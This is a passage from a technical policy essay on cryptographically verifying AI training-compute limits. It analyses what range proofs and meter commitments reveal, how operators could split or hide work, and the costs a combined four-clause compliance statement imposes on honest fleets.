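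These attacks are a smaller danger for sums of meter readings. The range proof described earlier always has 84 binary digits, so software that does the same work for a 0 as for a 1 takes the same time for any total. An operator can also generate its proofs on a machine that nobody else uses. The danger is greater if the operator generates them on a rented, shared machine, or if the proof concerns the training itself.

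### How much a yes or no can tell

Suppose a rule has k limits of increasing size, and the operator shows which of them it stayed below. The answer places its usage in one of k + 1 bands, and so carries on average at most

> log2(k + 1) bits

where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. With limits at 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, the three figures that appear in current or former law, there are four bands and at most two bits.

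A verifier learns far more if it can choose each limit after seeing the previous result than if the limits are fixed in advance. It can halve the remaining range each time by setting the new limit in the middle, so n proofs shrink the range by a factor of 2^n. It would need 2^n − 1 fixed limits to learn as much.

The verifier can calculate from the registry that the example fleet of 10,000 H100s can perform at most 2.56×10^25 FLOP in 30 days. The fleet runs at 40% of peak, so its true total is 1.025×10^25 FLOP. The table shows the search in units of 10^24 FLOP.

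| Proof | Limit the verifier asks about | Can the operator prove it? | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8 | yes | 0 to 12.8 |
| 2 | 6.4 | no | 6.4 to 12.8 |
| 3 | 9.6 | no | 9.6 to 12.8 |
| 4 | 11.2 | yes | 9.6 to 11.2 |
| 5 | 10.4 | yes | 9.6 to 10.4 |
| 6 | 10.0 | no | 10.0 to 10.4 |

After six questions, the verifier knows the fleet's usage to within about 2%. After 20, the remaining range is 2.4×10^19 FLOP, or six seconds of the fleet's work, so the operator has revealed practically as much as if it had published its total.

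Even a single proof can disclose a lot if the limit is close to actual use. A proof that the fleet stayed below 2.5×10^25 FLOP rules out only 2% of the range it could have used, while a proof that it stayed below 1.03×10^25 FLOP rules out 60%. If the verifier also has outside evidence of a minimum, for example from the electricity supply, a tight limit may let it work out actual use almost exactly. An operator that is free to choose its own limit should therefore not choose the lowest one it can prove just to impress the verifier.

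More frequent proofs also reveal more. Suppose the fleet has a lifetime threshold of 10^25 FLOP and reports every hour whether it is still below. The first time it can't prove this, the verifier learns the running total to within one hour's work, about 1.4×10^22 FLOP, or 0.14% of the threshold. Because the total never falls, it crosses the threshold in one of the month's 720 hours or in none, so the hourly results have 721 possible histories. They can therefore reveal up to 9.5 bits, compared with one bit for a single result at the end of the month. Under a law like the AI Act, where crossing the threshold is legal, large developers would routinely disclose this information.

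### Chips, clusters and rented machines

An operator that makes a separate proof for each chip discloses the size of its fleet, because anyone can count the proofs. Proving only a fleet total still discloses the size if the verifier receives each chip's hourly commitments. The example fleet sends 240,000 commitments a day, and dividing by 24 gives 10,000 chips.

Cryptocurrency exchanges face a similar problem when they prove that they hold enough money to repay their customers. Deng and Clark (2026) include the number of users among the facts such a proof should protect. A compute operator could hide its number of chips by moving its list of chips into the witness and proving that the list matches the registry's Merkle root. But somebody still has to check that the registry is complete, and will learn the number of chips by doing so. Rival states would find it hard to choose who does this,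 because the verifier has the strongest reason to check the registry that the operator most wants to hide.

Idle chips are easier to hide. A commitment to zero looks like any other commitment, so a fleet total doesn't show which of the powered-on chips did no work. Chips that were switched off remain visible because they send no readings. If the rule instead requires reporting whether each chip was idle, the verifier gets up to 240,000 bits a day from the example fleet. When 4,096 chips go from idle to busy in the same hour, the verifier can guess that they are working on one job.

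A cluster claim discloses such groups directly, because the operator has to list the members of each cluster. Claims about rented chips disclose business relationships. A verifier that combines a customer's commitments from five cloud providers learns which providers the customer uses and how many chip-hours it rents from each, but not how much the chips computed.

### Short windows and the rhythm of training

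Electricity companies faced the problem of short windows when they introduced smart meters. *A Lightweight Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering Billing Protocol with Dynamic Tariff Policy Adjustment* (2025) describes how detailed readings can show when people leave for work, cook, watch television and sleep.

Daily results can expose training in the same way. Take the operator whose customers need 10^23 FLOP a day and who occasionally runs the fleet at its usual speed of 3.4×10^23. If it has to report each day whether it exceeded 2×10^23, the results show which day each burst began and ended. They show its size only roughly, because a day above the threshold could contain anything from 2×10^23 to 8.5×10^23 FLOP. But a competitor might care more about the dates, since they suggest when the next model will be ready.

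Frequent proofs reveal less when one limit covers a long window and the operator always passes. With a sliding limit of 5×10^24 FLOP per 30 days, the hourly proofs look the same before, during and after a burst. The verifier learns that no 30-day stretch exceeded the limit, but it can't tell which stretches came close. The rate-and-burst limit has the same advantage as long as a commitment keeps the bucket's level hidden.

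### Runs and family trees

Per-run claims disclose how many runs a developer starts and when. The developer must commit to each run before training, so the commitment date is close to the start date. When the chain of published hashes stops, the run has ended or paused. A chain that stops after a tenth of the planned steps suggests a failed experiment, and three new chains in a week suggest a change of plan.

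A lineage claim can disclose which models a product came from. Akgül and colleagues' system makes the hashes of the starting model and the finished model public. Anyone can compute an open-weight model's hash and look for a match, so a company can't hide that it built its product on gpt-oss-120B, for example. A closed starting model is harder to identify, but if its hash appears in the proofs for two products, the verifier knows that both were built on the same model.

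The developer could instead prove that the parent is *some* entry in the verifier's register and that a hidden number equals the compute recorded for that entry. This requires a larger proof. It would still reveal the number of parents unless every proof had room for a fixed number of them, say eight, with zeros in the unused places.

### Estimating a model's size from a public counter

The proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, which calculates a run's compute from a private description of the training, specifies exactly what becomes public, including the limits, the running FLOP counter, the training length and schedule, the Merkle roots, the proof sizes and the result of each check. Its zero-knowledge guarantee covers proofs made one after another within one audit, but not several audits running at once.

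The counter lets a verifier follow the run as it happens. In the earlier example of a model with 200 billion parameters, the counter rises by 8.4×10^19 FLOP per step. If 1,000 steps take 5.9 hours, the machines are performing 4.0×10^18 FLOP/s. A verifier who knows that there are 10,000 H100s can then calculate that they run at 40% of peak, which shows how good the developer's engineers are. If the amount added per step changes, the verifier can tell that the developer has changed something in its training method, such as the amount of data per step.

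The counter can also give away the size of the model. Anyone who knows two of the three quantities in C ≈ 6PD (often written 6ND) can estimate the third:

> P ≈ C / (6 · D)

The final value of the counter gives C. The number of tokens, D, may be public because the rule limits it too, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list tokens among the quantities a developer could have to prove. Even if it isn't, the verifier picks random examples from the committed dataset, so it has to know how many there are. Seven billion examples of 1,000 tokens each make 7 trillion tokens, assuming that the developer uses each one once. With C = 8.4×10^24, the estimate is

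> P ≈ 8.4×10^24 / (6 × 7×10^12) = 2.0×10^11

or 200 billion parameters, which is correct. The formula also works for a real model. For Llama 3.1 405B, about 3.8×10^25 FLOP and 405 billion parameters imply 15.6 trillion tokens, the figure that Meta published.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues concede that outsiders can infer the number of layers and the approximate scale of the model, and reply that developers already disclose both under the rules the proof would serve. But the public numbers can add up to more than an approximate scale. In a common type of language model, each layer has about 12d² parameters, where d is the layer's width. With L layers, this gives

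> d ≈ √( P / (12 · L) )

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so its estimated width is about 16,370, close to the true width of 16,384. For a model with a conventional design like this, keeping the specification private therefore protects less than it seems to.

The estimate of P is a third too high if the counter includes recomputed work. For a mixture of experts, it gives only the parameters active for each token, which is about 32 billion out of roughly a trillion for Kimi K2. Ranges for C and D give only a range for P. For example, if C is between 8×10^24 and 10^25 and D is between 6 and 8 trillion, the model could have from 167 to 278 billion parameters.

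### What a hidden counter would change

The developer could keep the counter secret by publishing a commitment to it after each step:

> K(t) = g^F(t) · h^r(t)

F(t) is the counter and r(t) is a fresh random number. The proof shows that K(t) contains the previous hidden value plus the compute for one step, and that this sum is at most B. The verifier gets the same guarantee about the limit but sees only a series of random-looking numbers.

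This should add very little work to the proof. A hash-based commitment would suit the proof program better than the one above. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one hash takes about 75 elementary checks, compared with 2.6×10^13 for the proof of a full training step at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B. Akgül and colleagues already use hidden counters to prove that the number of training examples from each category is within its quota, and an auditor can request selected totals later.

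Even when the counter is hidden, the verifier knows that C is at most 10^25, because the limit is public. With 7 trillion tokens, the model can have at most 238 billion parameters, not far above the true 200 billion. With a limit of 10^26, the bound would be 2.4 trillion, which is too loose to be useful. The verifier also still sees the number of steps and their timing, because it counts exchanges on the network.

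### Ways to disclose less

Private electricity billing offers a useful model. *Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering* (Rial and Danezis, 2010) describes a protocol in which a tamper-resistant meter signs its readings and the utility signs its price list. The customer then proves that the bill is correct without disclosing any consumption. The price list corresponds to the limits in a compute rule, and the utility can change it without modifying the meter.

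A verifier that can choose what a claim measures can use that choice to learn individual readings. OWASP's *Engineering privacy-friendly computations* (2014) gives the example of a tariff that charges 1 for energy used at one particular time and 0 at all others, so that the bill equals a single reading. A compute verifier could isolate one hour in a similar way by asking about two sets of hours that differ only by that hour. The rule should therefore fix the limits, chips and periods in advance, and set how many questions the verifier may ask. This prevents the verifier from finding a total by halving the possible range with each question, but it also prevents a verifier with a reasonable suspicion from asking a sharper question, so it would have to send inspectors instead.

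**Scheduled proofs.** If proofs are due at the same time every day, their timing reveals nothing about the operator's work. For per-run claims, a developer could file a fixed number of commitments each month, say 20, and leave some of them empty. Outsiders would learn only that the developer started at most 20 runs. The developer has to pay for the empty proofs, and a run that doesn't fit the schedule has to wait. Software can also delay each proof until a fixed time has passed, as Akgül and colleagues did in some of their tests.

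**Padding.** If a rule makes totals public, the operator can overstate them to hide its actual usage. A limit still holds when the operator declares more than it used, as long as the padding is never deducted as permitted work. *Differentially Private Billing with Rebates* (Danezis, Kohlweiss and Rial, 2011) studies how much customers should add to their bills to provably hide their activities.

Padding can make an operator use up its compute allowance faster. Suppose the operator with occasional bursts uses 3×10^24 FLOP in each of ten quiet months and 5×10^24 in each of two busy ones. To make all the months look alike, it has to declare 5×10^24 every month. Its declared total for the year is then 6×10^25 instead of 4×10^25, so it uses up 50% more of any yearly allowance. The OWASP presentation suggests letting customers reclaim some of the excess after a long period, such as a year. Returning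 all of it would reveal that ten months were quiet, though not which ones.

The same presentation describes an extreme form of privacy in which a customer proves only that her payments cover her consumption, without revealing her monthly bills. An operator could likewise give a single combined result, proving in one step that every chip and every window complied. If the verifier already knows the chips and windows, and all of them pass, the combined result reveals exactly as much as 300,000 separate passes. It hides more when the number of units is secret, or when one of them fails and the operator doesn't want to show which. The drawback is that, after a failure, the verifier doesn't know where to send its inspectors.

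### Failed and refused proofs

A missing proof also tells the verifier something, because an operator that exceeded the limit can't produce a valid one. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or treat the refusal itself as an offense. One version of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' protocol counts missing and late proofs as non-compliance and never lets the verifier draw a new sample instead. Otherwise, a cheating developer could abandon every check it was about to fail.

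This strictness is necessary, but it makes a refusal hard to interpret. If every compliant operator can easily make a proof, the verifier will assume that one who refuses has something to hide, though the true reason may be a software fault, lost readings or a trade secret. A rule can allow a short period for repairs, as long as the operator must then prove the original statement.

An honest operator that slightly exceeds a limit must either reveal its usage more precisely or leave the verifier to suspect a much larger excess. At its usual speed, the example fleet exceeds a 30-day limit of 10^25 FLOP by 2.5% and fails the check. The operator could reassure the verifier by proving that it stayed below 1.03×10^25 FLOP, but the failure and the new proof together would disclose its usage to within 3%.

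### Verifiers that want more than pass or fail

Some verifiers want more than the minimum side disclosure. Heim and Koessler say that one of the main functions of a compute threshold is to give regulators a view of risky models. The former US executive order required developers to report ongoing and planned work on models above its threshold, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. A bare "pass" or "fail" would give a regulator little of this information. Public reports of how a company divides its compute also require it to disclose figures.

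Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could compromise secrets, hinder innovation, and concentrate information and power. How much to disclose therefore depends on who the verifier is. A domestic regulator bound to secrecy can reasonably see more than a rival state.

The same commitments can serve both verifiers. The operator gives the rival state a range proof, and gives the regulator the fleet's total for the month and the sum of the random numbers. The regulator checks that these match the product of the commitments, and so learns the exact total but no individual reading. The arrangement works only while the two verifiers don't share what they know. If the regulator's files leak, the rival state can use the commitments it already holds to confirm that the leaked total is genuine.

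## Which combination of claims works best, and what does it cost honest operators?

Every candidate claim leaves an operator some way to exceed the intended limit while technically following the rule. In the table, "closed" means the claim alone stops a tactic, and "open" means the operator can still use it.

| Claim | Window-splitting | Pacing | Division among clusters | Run-splitting | Omission | Side disclosure |
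|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-chip rate | Closed: gains an hour's work at most | Open: slow chips comply | Open: more chips, more computing | Closed: counts all work | Open: unlisted chips | Number of chips |
| Cluster total, fixed window | Open: up to 2B across a boundary | Open: B in every window | Open: K clusters get K·B | Closed: counts all work | Open: unlisted chips, lost readings | Which chips work together |
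| Fleet total, sliding window | Closed: covers every starting hour | Open: runs longer than the window | Closed: one sum for all chips | Closed: counts all work | Open: unlisted chips, lost readings | Number of chips, little else if it always passes |
| Rate-and-burst limit on the fleet | Closed: covers every stretch | Open: ρ a day, indefinitely | Closed: one sum for all chips | Closed: counts all work | Open: unlisted chips, lost readings | Number of chips, little else if it always passes |
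| Lifetime total of the fleet | Closed: never restarts | Closed: slow work counts in full | Closed: one sum for all chips | Closed: counts all work | Open: also retired chips | Number of chips, date of crossing the limit |
| Per-run total | Closed: has no window | Closed: counts until the run ends | Closed: follows the run | Open: "new" run from trained weights | Open: undeclared runs | Start dates, run lengths, sometimes model size |
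| Lineage total | Closed: has no window | Closed: counts until the run ends | Closed: follows the run | Closed: inherits earlier totals | Open: undeclared runs and teachers | The same, plus the model's ancestry |

A registry that counts missing readings as full use removes most of the gaps listed in the omission column for the five claims based on meters. It doesn't catch an undeclared training run, because the per-run and lineage totals cover only what the operator declares. A fleet total would include that run but can't distinguish it from computing done to serve customers. A good combination therefore uses the fleet total to find undeclared work and the lineage total to limit declared work.

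### A statement with four clauses

Let R be the registry of chips and x(u,t) the reading of chip u in hour t. The operator divides each hour's total into approved service s(t), the computing d(m,t) for each declared run m, and an unclassified remainder U(t). The combined statement is

> Registry: for every u in R and every t, x(u,t) is the signed reading, or 0 if the sequence numbers show that the chip was off, or else the chip's maximum
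> Adding up: Σ_{u in R} x(u,t) = s(t) + Σ_m d(m,t) + U(t), with no term below zero
> Remainder: Σ_{t in w} U(t) ≤ σ + ρ·|w| for every stretch of time w, where |w| is its length
> Lineage: Σ_{a in A(m)} own(a) ≤ B for every declared run m

As before, A(m) is the set containing m and all its ancestors. The amount own(a) is the sum of d(a,t) over all hours t, plus any certified computing for model a on other fleets.

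The operator claims that every registered chip is accounted for in every hour, and that all its computing went into approved service, declared training or a small remainder. The operator also claims that the remainder never exceeded a burst allowance plus an amount that grows at a steady rate, and that no declared model, together with its ancestors, used more than B of computing.

The four clauses still need limits that fit together. In the worst case, the operator secretly spends the whole remainder on its largest declared model. If H is the smallest forbidden run, D the longest time a run could usefully take, and e the amount of mislabeled work that checks might miss, the limits have to satisfy

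> B + σ + ρ·D + e ≤ H

With H = 10^25 FLOP and the 740 days that Rahman estimates for a world under a treaty, one choice is B = 5×10^24, σ = 10^24 and ρ = 5×10^21 a day. Over 740 days, ρ adds up to 3.7×10^24, which leaves 3×10^23 for e. If 3,000 random checks find no false label, at most about 0.1% of the classified work is mislabeled, with 95% confidence. For the example fleet of 10,000 H100s, that is at most about 2.5×10^23 FLOP over the same period, which is within the allowance for e.

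The statement is hard to evade because the same d(m,t) appears in two clauses. An operator that understates a run to stay below the lineage cap adds the missing amount to its remainder. If it overstates its other work to shrink the remainder, it must produce evidence for work it never did. Because negative terms are banned, it also can't offset an inflated service figure with a negative remainder.

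The evidence could come from the signed receipts that Petrie and colleagues propose, which let a verifier trace a model's computing back to its random initial weights.

Splitting work across time windows fails because the remainder limit covers every stretch of time, and the choice of D limits pacing. Dividing work among clusters gains nothing because the total covers the whole fleet. Splitting a run into several also fails because a run that continues from an earlier model inherits that model's total.

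An operator can still merge two compliant models in secret, because merging takes so little computing that it fits in the remainder. Approved service should therefore include only answers from models with a proven lineage, which would exclude the merged model. Operators can also benefit from computing done elsewhere by training on private data from an undeclared teacher model, and two operators can share an undeclared run.

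The largest gap is chips outside the registry. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as forbidden runs get smaller, finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to become intractable. They report that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s running at 40% of peak throughput would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 293 days, and no proof about registered chips would reveal it.

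### Two fleets that simple claims confuse

The test cases are two versions of the example fleet over 18 months of 30 days each: a *service fleet* that should pass and a *slow-training fleet* that should fail. The service fleet runs at its usual 40% of peak and performs 1.85×10^26 FLOP. Of this, 70% goes to customers, 29% to training 27 small models of about 2×10^24 FLOP each, all from fresh weights, and 1% to debugging and small experiments. The slow-training fleet has no customers. It uses 10^24 FLOP a month to train a single model, which reaches 1.8×10^25 FLOP, almost twice the limit.

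| Claim | Service fleet | Slow-training fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Each chip below 10% of peak | Fails: 40% | Passes: 3.9% on average |
| Each of five equal clusters below 5×10^24 a month | Passes: 2.1×10^24 | Passes: 2×10^23 |
| Fleet below 5×10^24 in any 30 days | Fails: 1.03×10^25 | Passes: 10^24 |
| Whole fleet, σ = 2×10^24 and ρ = 10^23 a day | Fails on day 9 | Passes: always below ρ |
| Lifetime total below 10^25 | Fails on day 30 | Fails after 300 days |
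| Each declared run below 10^25 | Passes: 2×10^24 | Passes if the operator splits or hides the run |
| Each lineage below 10^25 | Passes: 2×10^24 | Passes if the operator hides the run |
| Combined statement | Passes | Fails on day 36 if undeclared, after 150 days if declared |

Changing the limits would not fix the claims based on meters alone. The service fleet does about ten times as much computing every month as the slow-training fleet, so any fleet limit strict enough to stop the slow run would also stop the service. The same is true of limits on chips and clusters if both fleets spread their work evenly.

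The service fleet passes the combined statement because its unclassified work is 3.4×10^21 FLOP a day, below the limit of 5×10^21, and none of its models comes near the lineage cap. If the slow-training operator doesn't declare its run, the remainder grows by 3.3×10^22 FLOP a day and exceeds its limit on day 36, when the run has reached about 12% of the forbidden size. If the operator does declare it, the run must stop at the lineage cap of 5×10^24 FLOP.

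Its last option is to label the training as work for customers. It has no customers, so the first check would expose the lie. A company with real customers could hide the run better, but 10^24 FLOP a month is a tenth of the service fleet's work, so about 30 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding some of it.

### The bill for the service fleet

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proofs of training add 2–10% to the cost of training, which would add 0.6–2.9% to the service fleet's total computing. Proving one customer response in 10,000 adds less than another 1%. The training estimate excludes mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning.

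The lower cap on models may be a bigger burden. A plain limit of 10^25 FLOP would let the developer train a model twice as large as B allows. Better accounting would recover much of the difference. With ρ at 10^21 a day and σ at 2×10^23, B could rise to about 8.8×10^24, but the operator would have to classify 99.7% of its work.

Small failures in record-keeping can also push an operator over the remainder limit, because each missing reading adds a full hour at peak speed to the remainder. Once its debugging and experiments are counted, the service fleet can lose only about 0.2% of its readings every month and stay within the limit. With 2% missing, as in the earlier example, it would exceed the limit in under three months.

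Recomputation could cause an honest operator to fail even with perfect records. With full recomputation, about a quarter of the operations in training are repeats. For the service fleet's 27 models, that is 1.3×10^25 FLOP in 18 months, while the remainder is allowed to total only 3.7×10^24. Excusing this amount would be dangerous because, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns, an operator could claim to have recomputed and use the time for illicit work. In this example the gap alone is large enough for a forbidden run. The training proof therefore has to show that the repeated operations took place.

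Baker and colleagues discuss a similar problem in schemes that estimate computing from outside. A cautious estimate protects the verifier but can leave an honest operator unable to account for computing it never did. They suggest assuming an efficiency that operators can achieve in practice and helping operators reach it, possibly with compensation. The verifier could also forbid recomputation, but training would then be substantially less efficient. Inference normally involves no recomputation, so it doesn't have this problem.

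The combined statement gets harder to satisfy as fleets grow, because H stays the same. For a fleet of a million H100s, a remainder of 5×10^21 FLOP a day is 0.015% of its work, and no sampling scheme discussed so far comes close to classifying the other 99.985%. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on verifying inference, lists proofs that account for more than 95% of computation among three measures that could substantially slow training. Such proofs can't rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP, because the missing 5% could produce one in 585 days on the example fleet and in six days on a million H100s.

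Large operators could instead make their service chips physically unsuitable for large training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes dividing the chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and only enough outside bandwidth for text. A pod of 64 H100s can do at most 4×10^24 FLOP in 740 days at full 16-bit speed, so it could not push a model already trained with 5×10^24 FLOP past the limit. If the rule counts 8-bit operations equally, the pod has to be half as large. The operator would then need to classify only the work on its other chips.

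However, such pods may be unable to handle images or video. New training methods could also defeat them. Rahman models large training runs over connections of 100 megabits a second, slower than many household connections, so the bandwidth cap would have to be far below that.

### Simpler claims for three settings

A domestic reporting duty needs much less than the combined statement, because crossing the threshold is legal. A sensible rule would require each developer to prove that every model it has not reported has a lineage total below 10^25 FLOP. A small operator could prove a lifetime total instead. The regulator can inspect company logs if it suspects an undeclared model, so the proof doesn't need a limit on the remainder. Ansari suggests adapting the counters in existing chips for domestic rules where providers cooperate, and reserving tamper-proof enclosures for cases that need more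 assurance.

Chip-hours are the most practical quantity for a cloud provider vouching for a customer. Heim and colleagues find that providers largely already hold the data needed to tell how much computing a customer used and whether it was for training or inference. Checking finer details, such as the training data, would require access to the customer's code and data.

The provider could certify that a customer used less than 2.8 million H100-hours in any 740-day period, which keeps 16-bit work below 10^25 FLOP even at full speed. A customer that rents 150 H100s throughout would pass on its invoices alone. A customer that rents 300 would fail, even though it performs only 7.6×10^24 FLOP at 40% of peak. It would need meter readings or a lineage proof. If a customer uses several providers, the certified hours would have to be added together.

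The provider should not rely on automatic classification to excuse a customer that exceeds the limit. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. Their accuracy also falls when a customer spreads training over several providers.

A treaty between rivals needs the strongest assurance, but the tools it needs most are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip governance mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely. A treaty signed sooner would have to replace some of the cryptography with physical access, for example by separating training facilities from inference facilities and switching off everything the inspectors can't verify.

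Baker and colleagues say that if a rule restricts only development, it can be enough to verify how much computing went to development and then examine only that part. In the training facilities, inspectors would add up all the computing and re-run samples of each declared run. In the inference facilities, they would check the bandwidth limits and which models the chips serve. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes equipment that operators could quickly add to existing data centers for such checks.

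The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s. This exemption suits the treaty's main prohibition better than its separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, because 16 H100s running at full speed could reach that limit in 73 days.

Treaty parties also need a procedure for failures with innocent explanations, such as a batch of lost readings. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification through a permanent commission like those in arms control, then checking the suspicious facility more intensively.

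### Is a simple rule better?

Critics can reasonably object that the combined statement is too complicated. Negotiators would have to agree on H, D, B, σ and ρ, what counts as approved service, and what evidence proves it. Auditors would have to understand how the clauses interact, and a mistake in any clause could let a forbidden run through. The remainder limit alone needs far more inequalities than a monthly fleet limit.

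The tools are also harder to develop. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* explains that some verification tools can serve several rules, while others work for only one claim. It asks governments and companies which claims matter most. If negotiators keep changing a complicated statement, engineers may build tools for a version that nobody adopts.

Some simple rules are also robust. Baker and colleagues point out that checking a cap on how many chips an operator may own requires only declarations and a search for undeclared clusters, with no evidence of how the chips are used. But the cap would have to be 158 H100s per operator to rule out 10^25 FLOP in 740 days at full speed, which would close most of the AI industry.

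The two fleets are the best argument for accepting some complexity. Most of the simple claims allowed a training run of nearly twice the limit, and the lifetime total stopped it only by also stopping a legitimate business. An easily understood rule is little use if an operator can satisfy it and still train the model it was meant to prevent. The drafter can drop a clause if another check covers the same violation, as inspections do in the treaty example, but should first test the shorter statement against a slow run and an undeclared one.

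Most of the complexity also falls on the operators that need it. An operator that declares no service and no training can count all its computing as remainder and prove only the registry and remainder clauses. A fleet of up to about 146 H100s running at 40% of peak can do this indefinitely.
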